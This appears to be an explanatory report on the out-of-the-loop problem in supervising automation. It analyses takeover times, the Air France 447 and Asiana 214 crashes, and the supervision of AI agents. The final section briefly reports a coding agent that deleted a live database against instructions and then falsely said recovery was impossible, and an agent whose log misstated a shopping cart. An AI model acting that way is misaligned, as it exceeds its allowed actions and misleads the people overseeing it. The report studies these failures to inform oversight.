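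Gaze checks may still be useful despite the experiment's results. A separate analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a camera might identify many at-risk drivers well before a failure. But it can't confirm that a driver who is looking ahead at the critical moment knows that the car won't brake. Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors as widely validated for predicting takeover time, and measures of the driver's mental state as only emerging. The technology is most developed for checking whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, which made no detectable difference on the test track.

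### Operators who are somewhere else

Some automated cars carry nobody who could take over. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes remote operators in control centres who help passengers, manage fleets, guide a stuck car, or drive it from a distance. An operator who answers a call from an unfamiliar car knows almost nothing about its situation at first. The operator hasn't seen the last few minutes of the journey, can't feel the car move, and depends on its cameras and sensors.

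Companies can avoid much of this problem by having the car stop before it signals for help, which gives the operator minutes rather than seconds to respond. On a shuttle service in Bryan, Texas, an operator authorised the vehicle to restart after it had stopped for a pedestrian or an object. In Nissan's system, the operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it by itself. Neither operator has to steer, so neither has to stabilise the vehicle. But a car that stops in a line of traffic can also be a hazard, and some industry experts doubt that stopping is always the right response.

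Mutzenich and colleagues note that having one operator for each car would make little economic sense. When cars share operators, the takeover also includes waiting for one to become free. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person looks after 20 cars and each needs two minutes of help an hour. The operator is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so about two-thirds of new requests will have to wait. This wait is acceptable if the car has stopped on a quiet street, but not if someone must steer it within seven seconds.

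### From hours to less than a second

Outside driving, people often have far longer to respond, but extra time alone does not guarantee that they regain control. The cases below come from very different systems. The times run from the first sign of trouble until someone stopped it or it was too late to do so.

| Case | Time | What the people lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo on the test track | About 3 seconds | The knowledge that the car would not act |
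| China Airlines flight 006 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Awareness of the growing bank |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Probably a running total of the losses |
| Pipeline at Marshall, Michigan | Over 17 hours | A correct diagnosis |

Process plant operators often have minutes to respond where a driver has seconds. The extra time gives them a chance to understand what the process is doing if they have the right information, but even minutes can be too few. An operator who has not been following the plant and has ten minutes to deal with a fault has less time than the operators Bainbridge described chose to spend getting a feel for the process before an ordinary shift.

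At the other extreme, the time available can be shorter than any human response. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people who only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. If a failure does all its damage in half a second, even an attentive, practised supervisor with the controls and authority to stop the machine can't do so in time. A supervisor who waits for the machine to raise the alarm can also be left with too little time, as in Tempe, where the system recognised the danger barely a second before impact.

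Speed matters less when the damage builds up gradually. Knight Capital lost about $163,000 a second on average. If the losses were steady, stopping the program after ten seconds would have been far too late to prevent the first trades but would have limited the loss to about $1.6 million instead of $440 million. If a program sends the whole sum in one irreversible transfer, the supervisor can only act beforehand, by setting a limit that triggers an automatic shutdown or by approving each transfer, which slows the program to a person's reading speed.

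## Why did the crew of Air France 447 fail to recover?

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had switched off 4 minutes and 23 seconds earlier, in level flight, with both engines working normally. Searchers found the flight recorders on the seabed nearly two years after the crash, and the French investigation agency BEA reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

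The accident is often used to illustrate the out-of-the-loop problem. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, pair it with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and describe the operators in both as powerless because they could not work out what had failed or what to do about it. Wickens also lists it among cases where people could not cope when automation failed. The flight recorder data support only part of this reading.

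### Ice in the speed probes

An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure inside the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three of these probes, all heated. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure inside then drops and the indicated speed drops with it, although the aircraft has not slowed down. In the BEA's example, an A330 cruising at 272 knots would show 97 knots, and its altitude would read about 300 feet too low. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

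When the three airspeed readings on flight 447 stopped agreeing, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules computers use to turn a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The alternate law that applied here lacked this protection, and the stick worked the roll controls directly.

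A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too large, even if the engines are running normally. Increasing the angle adds lift up to a point, beyond which the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle. In normal cruise, the A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle that sets off the stall warning, and the cockpit displays do not show the angle of attack.

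### From disconnection to impact

The captain, aged 58, had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32, had 2,936 flying hours and was the captain's designated stand-in. The monitoring pilot, in the left-hand seat, was 37 and had 6,547 hours. Times below are in UTC.

| Time | Aircraft and warnings | Crew |
|---|---|---|
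| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects with an alarm; speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots | Pilot flying says "I have the controls" and moves the stick back and left |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Two very short stall warnings | Pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Aircraft begins to climb steeply | Monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | Left display correct again, at 223 knots; altitude about 37,000 feet | Monitoring pilot has asked several times for a descent; pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat |
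| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins | Pilot flying raises the nose again, with thrust at maximum; monitoring pilot is calling the captain |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots | Pilot flying continues to pull back |
| 2:11:37 | Aircraft is falling after reaching about 38,000 feet | Monitoring pilot takes control; pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute; speeds disappear and the stall warning stops within seconds | Captain returns |
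| 2:12:02 | Thrust at idle | Pilot flying says "I have no more displays" |
| About 2:12:17 | Speeds and stall warning return | Pilot flying lowers the nose |
| 2:13:32 | Nearing 10,000 feet | Pilot flying calls out the height |
| About 2:13:47 | Still stalled | Both pilots move their sticks; pilot flying tells his colleague to take control |
| 2:14:17 | Ground proximity warnings | |
| 2:14:28 | Impact | |

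The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10:00 and found that the pilot flying had caused most of the climb. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its altitude and nose angle would hardly have changed.

By the end of the recording, the stall had become unusual. The nose was 16° above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling at about 108 knots while moving forward at 107. It was descending at an angle of about 45°, so if we ignore the wind, the air was meeting the aircraft at about 60° to the direction its nose pointed.

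At first the pilots needed only to lower the nose a little. When recovery became impossible can only be estimated, because BEA's simulation was valid only for conditions covered by flight tests, and the aircraft soon left those. It was probably around 2:13:32. The aircraft had been at about 35,000 feet when the captain came in, but by then it was at about 10,000 feet and losing roughly 180 feet every second. If the pilots had needed 20 seconds to end the stall, they would have lost another 3,600 feet, and then more while pulling out of the dive.

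### Why the stall warning stopped

Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers reject the angle readings and switch off the stall warning to prevent false alarms. On flight 447, the measured airspeeds dropped this low because the aircraft was so deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40°. The warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds.

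When the pilot flying lowered the nose about half a minute later, the measured speeds rose and the stall warning came back. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but the warning could easily have discouraged him from continuing.

The reversal can't explain how the aircraft came to stall, since the pilot had already pulled back through most of those 54 seconds. It was also inconsistent, as the warning returned ten times after 2:11:45 and BEA linked two of those returns to the pilot raising the nose.

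The ice had also interfered with the first two warnings. The angle that triggers the alarm depends on the measured speed, and false low speeds raised it to about 10°. As a result, the crew heard two bursts of less than a second each, which were easy to dismiss because they stopped by themselves, when the warning should have lasted for several seconds.

### Were the pilots out of the loop beforehand?

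The crew showed little sign of inattention. In the minutes before the failure, they discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence, turned 12° left (probably to avoid a storm on the radar), and switched on the engine de-icing. BEA heard no sign of drowsiness on the recording, although it could not establish how well the crew had slept in Rio.

Unlike the autopilot on flight 006, which masked a growing problem from the captain for minutes, the autopilot on flight 447 disconnected abruptly with a loud alarm. The pilot flying took control almost immediately, so the crew's failure to recover can't be attributed to a slow first response caused by a vigilance decrement or complacency.

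The pilots' attention did fail afterwards. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they never mentioned the stall warning or the buffet, the shaking that comes with an approaching stall. BEA cites research showing that people with a heavy workload can fail to take in an alarm, especially when it seems to contradict what they see. This failure came from overload, so more stimulating monitoring work would not have prevented it.

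The case for lost situation awareness is much stronger. Within 11 seconds, the monitoring pilot noticed that the speeds were gone, and he then mentioned alternate law. But neither pilot connected the missing speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, or recognised the stall. They perceived some elements of the situation but did not comprehend what they meant.

It is less clear that this came from watching an autopilot. A pilot flying by hand would have lost the same speed readings, though he might have known better what nose angle kept the aircraft level (about 2.5°), which would have helped. The recorders cannot show whether the pilot flying pulled back because he lacked that knowledge.

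The captain was the most clearly out of the loop. He returned after nearly ten minutes away, just as the speed readings disappeared and the stall warning stopped. He had less than three minutes to work out the situation from scratch, as a remote operator must when an unfamiliar car requests help.

The pilot flying's manual handling was poor. He moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11° in ten seconds. He had the roll under control by about 2:10:49 but never controlled the pitch for long.

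The pilot flying may have lost the skills he needed, or he may never have had them. An internal Air France report from 2006 found the flying abilities of some long-haul pilots weak, which could be a sign of decay. But his training record suggests that he had hardly practised for this situation. He had flown in alternate law and practised responding to an approaching stall in an A320 simulator in 2004. His one recorded exercise with unreliable speeds, four months before the accident, took place shortly after take-off, in normal law and with no alarms. A high nose and high thrust are appropriate at that stage of flight, so he may have repeated what he had practised, though nothing in the record confirms it.

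### What other crews did

BEA also studied thirteen similar events on Airbus A330s and A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, which makes these events the best available test of the out-of-the-loop explanation. Four crews did not identify the speeds as unreliable, and BEA found no evidence that any crew had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within safe limits, although nine had stall warnings. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

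The investigators asked whether another crew would have responded the same way. On this evidence, another crew might well have missed the procedure too, but probably would not have held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crews on all these flights were supervising an autopilot, so that alone cannot explain why only one flight crashed. It may still have contributed, since thirteen safe outcomes do not show that the risk was low.

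A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which was not among the thirteen, came closer. When its autopilot disengaged after at least two probes had iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

### Startle

The TAM pilots' first reaction looks like startle, an involuntary response that can disrupt thinking and movement for a few seconds after a sudden event. Startle would also explain the abrupt first inputs on flight 447. The alarm came at night, in cloud, after hours of uneventful flight, just as a gust rolled the aircraft to the right.

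But startle fades quickly, and the pilot flying was still holding the nose up a minute and a half later. A slower kind of surprise may explain more of this. According to the BEA, someone who meets an event that does not fit their understanding of the situation may have to rebuild that understanding, which takes time and mental effort. Further alarms and changing displays kept interrupting the crew as they tried to rebuild theirs.

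### Misleading displays

Some of the displays showed guidance to climb. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times. Between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36 they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and for most of the long stall warning they were set for 1,400 feet a minute. The unreliable airspeed procedure requires pilots to switch the bars off, but the crew never did. Nobody knows how closely the pilot flying followed the bars, though he did lower the nose for a time when his colleague asked him to.

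The speed display may have misled him too. Around the time the long warning began, an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead probably showed the aircraft accelerating. BEA notes that pilots learn in training to regard flying too fast as a serious danger, even though modern aircraft are less vulnerable to it. A fear of overspeed would explain why the thrust was at idle by 2:12:02. It fits less well with the maximum thrust a minute earlier, unless the crew had changed their minds.

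These displays help explain the confusion, but the crew had other evidence of a stall. The aircraft was losing altitude very fast with its nose up and, for a while, its engines near full power.

### Two copilots and no captain

The monitoring pilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague to descend, but he did not insist and began calling the captain. When he later took control, he lost it almost immediately, and neither pilot formally announced that he was taking priority.

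The two copilots' roles made the situation harder to sort out. The less experienced pilot was flying the aircraft and standing in for the captain, while the more experienced one was supposed to monitor him. Under Air France's rules, the captain started an emergency procedure by calling out its name. No regulation required special training for two copilots left in charge, and BEA could not confirm that the captain had agreed with them on how to divide tasks during flight preparation.

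Better teamwork might have saved the flight in the first 45 seconds, when one pilot had noticed the climb and his display was showing the correct speed again. It would have been less likely to help after the captain returned, because by then none of the three pilots seems to have understood what was happening.

### Known faults and BEA's recommendations

Air France had received nine pilot reports of unreliable speeds on its A330s and A340s between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of which mentioned a stall warning. The airline pressed Airbus for a solution, and in April 2009 decided to replace the probes on the whole fleet. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, six days before the accident, but Flight 447's aircraft still had the old ones. According to AVweb, the European regulator had considered the problem and decided not to require the change.

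The airline had also told its pilots about the incidents in a November 2008 bulletin. The bulletin said that crews had felt no sign of an approaching stall "despite the activation of the stall warning", and did not repeat the procedure for unreliable speeds. The warnings in the events that BEA studied can be explained, because the aircraft were in alternate law at cruising speed, in turbulence, with very little margin before a stall. But a pilot who read the bulletin could reasonably have concluded that the warnings were false.

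The BEA described the accident as a succession of events. The probes gave inconsistent speeds, the pilot flying destabilised the aircraft, and the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the right procedure. The monitoring pilot was late to notice the deviation from the flight path, and the pilot flying did not correct it enough. The crew then failed to recognise the approach to a stall and, later, the stall itself.

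Most of that list concerns the crew, but BEA addressed its 41 recommendations to aviation authorities. They covered pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design, the relief of the captain, certification, how the industry learns from incidents, flight recorders, air traffic control, and search and rescue. Addressing the authorities fits the evidence from the other crews, because if many pilots would miss the same procedure, replacing one of them does little to make the next flight safer.

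### The manslaughter case

In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash (CNA, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*). The judge found several acts of negligence but said that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a conviction (Jowhar, *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*).

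The Paris Court of Appeal heard the case between September and December 2025 and convicted Air France and Airbus on 21 May 2026, fining each the maximum of €225,000. LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* summarises the accusations that Air France had not trained its crews for iced-up probes, and that Airbus had done too little to warn airlines about the fault or ensure suitable training. Both companies said they would appeal.

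The court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. This finding of legal fault does not mean that the pilots' inputs played no part in the stall, and the presiding judge described their actions as occurring within a causal chain. The court also did not have to decide whether startle, poor training or years of supervising an autopilot best explains why the pilot flying kept pulling back.

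## Why did the crew of Asiana 214 not notice the falling speed?

The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 thought the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically, was still controlling their speed after it had stopped. The crew of flight 447, by contrast, knew they had lost their autopilot because an alarm sounded when it disconnected. The Asiana flight, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of the 291 passengers. The main account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* quotes it at length.

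### Landing without a glideslope

Airliners usually follow two radio beams to the runway. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the glideslope shows whether it is above or below a 3° descent path. San Francisco's glideslopes were out of service that day. The weather was clear, so the crew made a visual approach, judging their descent mainly by looking outside. Four lights beside the runway help pilots judge their height. Two white and two red mean the aircraft is on the path, more white means it is too high, and more red means it is too low.

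The pilot flying, in the left seat, was a captain with 9,684 flying hours who was still training on the 777. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he had flown it for only 33.5 hours and had made every approach with an instrument landing system. The monitoring pilot, in the right seat, had 3,208 hours on the 777 but was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them.

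The aircraft was close to the right path 14 nautical miles from the runway. A controller then told the crew to fly at 180 knots until five miles out. When the pilot flying selected that speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the aircraft drifted above the path until it was about 400 feet too high at five miles. Test pilots who started from that point in a simulator could not stabilize the approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

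### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

An aircraft's speed depends on both its thrust and its pitch, since lowering the nose gains speed and raising it loses speed. Which of these controls the 777's speed depends on the mode:

| Arrangement | What pitch controls | What controls speed |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in vertical speed mode, autothrottle in speed mode | Rate of descent | Autothrottle |
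| Autopilot descending in flight level change mode, autothrottle in HOLD | Speed | Autopilot, through pitch |
| Pilot steering by hand to stay on the path, autothrottle in HOLD | Descent path | Nothing, unless a pilot moves the thrust levers |

About 3.5 miles from the runway, the pilot flying switched from vertical speed mode to flight level change, expecting to descend faster. But that mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which he had set to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the thrust levers moved forward to begin a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

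Pulling the thrust levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not move the levers. Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added this mode so that pilots could adjust thrust temporarily without disconnecting the autothrottle. In other modes, a "wake-up" feature can restore automatic thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, but it does not work in HOLD.

The crew had used HOLD earlier in the same descent. The cockpit transcript in Gregor (2013), *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, shows the instructor reading the mode aloud about seven minutes before, and the pilot flying acknowledging it. HOLD was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling speed through pitch. After the pilot flying took manual control, HOLD on the display meant that no automatic system was controlling speed.

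Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which automatic mode is active or what it will do. The pilot flying made two such mistakes within seconds. He expected flight level change to take the aircraft down, and he expected the autothrottle to resume controlling speed after he had moved the thrust levers.

The crew then nearly corrected the problem by accident. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both switches off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, but the crew turned off only the left one.

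### The last 84 seconds

| Time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 ft | 172 knots | Pilot flying selects flight level change |
| 11:26:33 | About 1,400 ft | About 167 knots | Thrust levers reach idle; autothrottle enters HOLD |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 ft | 165 knots | Selected speed becomes 137 knots |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 ft | 151 knots | Aircraft is still 243 feet above the path |
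| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Speed is on target, but thrust is still at idle |
| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | All four runway lights are red |
| 11:27:34 | | | Instructor says "it's low" |
| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 ft | 110 knots | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 11:27:46 | 39 ft | 103 knots | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |
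| 11:27:48 | | 105 knots | Instructor calls "go around" |
| 11:27:50 | | 106 knots | Impact |

For the first 42 seconds in HOLD, the crew wanted the speed to fall. The falling speed became a problem only at 11:27:15, when thrust should have increased but did not. The pilots therefore had to notice the lack of an increase when their speed was exactly right and their height nearly right. The engines were turning at 24% of full speed instead of the about 56% needed for a steady descent, and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700.

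The low-speed alert came too late to be much use. It sounded 11 seconds before impact. Tests suggested that a go-around begun at that moment would probably have cleared the ground, but that one begun any later would probably have failed. The instructor pushed the thrust levers about four seconds after the alert. That isn't especially slow compared with drivers taking over from automation, but engines also need several seconds to build up thrust from idle. The alert was designed for cruising flight, where a crew has far more height and time. The Board wanted an alert for landing that accounts for height and engine response.

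### What each pilot could have seen

"HOLD" appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds. The pilot flying did not announce that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps at the time. None of the three pilots noticed the new mode. The Board found this unsurprising because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

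The speed itself was easier to see. Both displays showed the current airspeed and where it was heading, with red marks at the dangerous end of the scale. The thrust levers were also at idle, which a pilot could have seen or felt.

The force on the control column was another clue to the falling speed, but the pilot flying had weakened it. Pilots normally trim the 777, adjusting it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling. In Rosenkrans (2015), *Lasting Impact*, NTSB investigator William Bramble explains that this pilot had not trimmed and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at approach speed. That made a few more pounds hard to notice. He had come from the Airbus A320, which he did not trim by hand.

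The pilot flying told investigators that a bright light briefly blinded him before he looked down and saw the low speed. The instructor saw no such light. He recalled noticing a speed of 120 knots at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle was not working. The observer remembered that at about the same height he saw the red marks rise and could no longer see the runway over the nose. He had called out "sink rate" earlier, but the transcript attributes no speed warning to him.

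At least one pilot noticed the falling speed roughly 11 seconds before anyone added thrust. The instructor's "it's low" could have meant speed or height. The pilot flying apparently took it to mean height and raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. Each of the two also thought the other was responsible for calling a go-around.

These recollections are approximate. The pilot flying remembered three red lights and one white at 500 feet, but the flight data show that he would have seen three white and one red. The observer thought he had noticed the low speed 5 to 10 seconds before impact, but the aircraft passed the height he remembered 18 seconds before impact.

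### Why did they not check sooner?

The pilot flying misunderstood the automation, which helps explain why the crew did not notice the falling speed. He believed that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and that it would add thrust by itself if the aircraft got too slow, as on the A320. He also said he was not confident in his understanding and needed to study more.

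He was not the only one who had not known that HOLD gave no protection against low speed. One instructor captain learned it only after the accident, and a simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 did not know it until 2012. Asiana's chief 777 pilot did know, and said that this was in the manual but not in the airline's training curriculum.

Pilots can see that they are flying too slowly even if they do not understand HOLD, but the false belief gave the crew of flight 214 less reason to look. The 737 crew at Amsterdam in 2009 missed the same easy check when their automatic throttle malfunctioned, whereas the one on flight 214 worked as designed.

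Bramble says people check automated functions less as they get busier with manual tasks, as Parasuraman and colleagues found in their experiment with three jobs. The Asiana pilots had created much of their own workload by getting too high. Around 500 feet, they were finishing the landing checklist and trying to stop a fast descent. Moray and Inagaki object that nobody can call an operator complacent without saying how much checking is enough. Their objection is weaker here because airspeed is critical near the ground and Asiana's procedures required pilots to call out deviations.

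The pilot flying was also partly in the loop, controlling the descent by hand while relying on a computer for the speed. In a study by Casner and colleagues, 747 pilots had the most trouble with speed in a similar arrangement, so handing part of a task back to a person may leave them too busy to check the rest.

The evidence on manual flying is harder to interpret. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use automation as much as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*. The Board thought that with more manual practice on the 777, this pilot would most likely have trimmed properly, noticed the speed and added thrust. That is plausible, but he was new to the aircraft, so he may never have learned to do this on a 777. Bramble makes a stronger case that skill in planning the descent had faded, because pilots who always have a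 glideslope don't need to work out their height for themselves.

Training probably mattered in other ways. The pilot had never before flown a visual approach without a glideslope in a real 777, and he was afraid of failing his training flight if the lights showed he was too low. No experienced instructor had ever watched his instructor supervise a trainee on a real flight.

Fatigue probably contributed, but its effect is difficult to separate from the other causes. The crash happened at 03:28 Seoul time, and the pilot flying had slept too little beforehand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), Bramble also treated the crew's inconsistent use of procedures as a sign of tiredness. That is weaker evidence, because a busy crew with unclear roles might have skipped the same callouts even when fully rested.

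### The Board, Boeing and Asiana

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four crew failures as the probable cause: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring the airspeed inadequately, and delaying the go-around. It lists five contributing factors:

- the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately
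- the crew's nonstandard communication about those systems
- the pilot flying's inadequate training in visual approaches
- the instructor's inadequate supervision
- fatigue

Board members stressed different parts of this. Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand" and that "the human must be the boss", according to AOPA, a pilots' association. Robert Sumwalt, who partly dissented, put more weight on the design and how poorly pilots understood it. He pointed out that in 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 had been alarmed when a Boeing 787 with much the same logic did not maintain its speed. Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals, but Sumwalt said it did nothing for the 777. (The Asiana simulator instructor, however, said he had learned about the problem from a 2012 update to the 777 manual.)

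Before the Board ruled, Boeing and Asiana both placed primary responsibility on the pilots, but they disagreed about the autothrottle. Asiana said the crew had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough (Claims Journal, 2014), and it wanted Boeing to change the design. It also asked for an audible low-speed alert that would leave enough time for a safe go-around (AIN, *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design*, 2014). Boeing said the crew had "numerous cues" and that all systems had worked as expected and had not contributed to the accident.

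Boeing was right that nothing had malfunctioned, but that does not answer the criticism that the design was confusing. Asiana's argument also reflects badly on the airline, because one of its own ground instructors had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed and had warned a class that included the pilot flying. The instructor called it an "anomaly", and according to Cox, the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

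### Flight 447 and flight 214

| | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Disconnected with an alarm | Stopped controlling speed, with a small change on the displays |
| Crew's belief | The autopilot had gone | The autothrottle was maintaining speed |
| Airspeed displays | Wrong at first, then correct for a time | Correct throughout |
| Time from loss of automation to impact | 4 minutes 23 seconds | 1 minute 17 seconds |
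| Main difficulty | Understanding the situation and controlling the aircraft | Noticing the low speed, then acting on it |

Flight 214 is the better example of mode confusion and of reduced checking by a busy crew. Flight 447 better illustrates a crew's failure to understand the situation after the automation disconnects, along with startle and poor manual handling. Neither shows the kind of vigilance decrement Mackworth studied, because both crews were busy at the critical moments.

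The two accidents also call for different remedies. An earlier and clearer alarm might well have saved flight 214, because its crew only had to add thrust in time. But flight 447's crew heard a stall warning for 54 seconds and did not recover.

### What accidents cannot show

Accidents like these show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is, because people choose them for study because something went wrong. The crew of flight 214, for example, continued an unstable approach when they should have gone around at 500 feet. Going around would have prevented the crash. But the Board cites industry statistics showing that in about 97% of unstable approaches, crews continue to a landing, so continuing does little to distinguish this crew from the many that landed safely.

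According to Sentinel Colorado, Boeing replied to the Board's findings that crews had used the system for over 200 million flight hours and more than 55 million safe landings. These figures suggest that such crashes are very rare, but a "safe landing" could include one where the crew noticed a dangerously low speed just in time. Asiana's ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times without an accident.

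Accident reports also leave out most of the accidents that automation prevents. If an autothrottle adds thrust for a distracted crew and the aircraft lands normally, investigators have no accident to study. Comparing accident rates before and after airlines adopted autothrottles would not isolate their effect, because aircraft, training and air traffic control changed over the same years.

Flight data from ordinary landings would be more informative. Researchers could count how often 777s descended below 1,000 feet at idle thrust with the autothrottle in HOLD, and measure how long crews took to add thrust after reaching their target speed. That would show how often this problem occurs, including when pilots caught it. To find out how many low-speed events the automation prevents, they would also need to count the landings on which the autothrottle added thrust before the pilots did.

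## Do people who supervise AI agents fall out of the loop?

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person sets the goal and supervises. Most of the evidence about this work comes from programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that programming made up nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface. Companies can log each approval and interruption, which gives researchers data on everyday use that accident reports lack.

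### Four jobs

| Job | What the person does | Closest known cause of failure | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving steps | Allows or refuses an action, such as running a command | Complacency, automation bias | Students who accepted a wrong diagnosis |
| Watching | Follows the agent's actions and interrupts if needed | Vigilance decrement, mind wandering | Mackworth's clock |
| Reviewing | Checks finished code or a finished report | Passive processing | Endsley and Kiris's navigation task |
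| Resuming | Takes over a half-completed task | Lost situation awareness, skill decay | The captain who returned to flight 447's cockpit |

The comparison with earlier research is weakest for monitoring, because Mackworth's observers had almost nothing to see, while an agent can produce more text than anyone can read. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

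Agents' errors can also look like good work. The crew of flight 447 knew at once that their speed readings had failed, but a supervisor may get no such sign from an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used an agent to order pizza and side dishes. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

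Supervisors of AI agents can't rehearse a fixed set of failures as pilots do, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an open-ended task might go wrong. They may also disagree about which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Moray and Inagaki's question of how much checking is enough is therefore even harder to answer with AI agents than in a cockpit.

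One person may also run several agents at once. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that agents that delegate to other agents speed up the work and leave the operator less time to intervene. They did not test this on operators.

Unlike a pilot, the supervisor of an agent can often pause it and take an hour to work out what it has done, so the time budget often doesn't matter. But a pause can't undo an action. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

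### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and added five of her own.

| Irony | Main support |
|---|---|
| AI is still not very intelligent | Errors by chatbots and machine vision, and an argument that pattern recognition lacks a model of cause and effect |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | Studies of how poorly people understand automation, and an argument that learned behaviour is harder to inspect and can change |
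| The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its weaknesses | A meta-analysis of 37 studies and a survey of Tesla drivers |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Research on biased systems and on people who anchor on a recommendation |
| The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its reliability | A test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80% of 100 misinformation topics |

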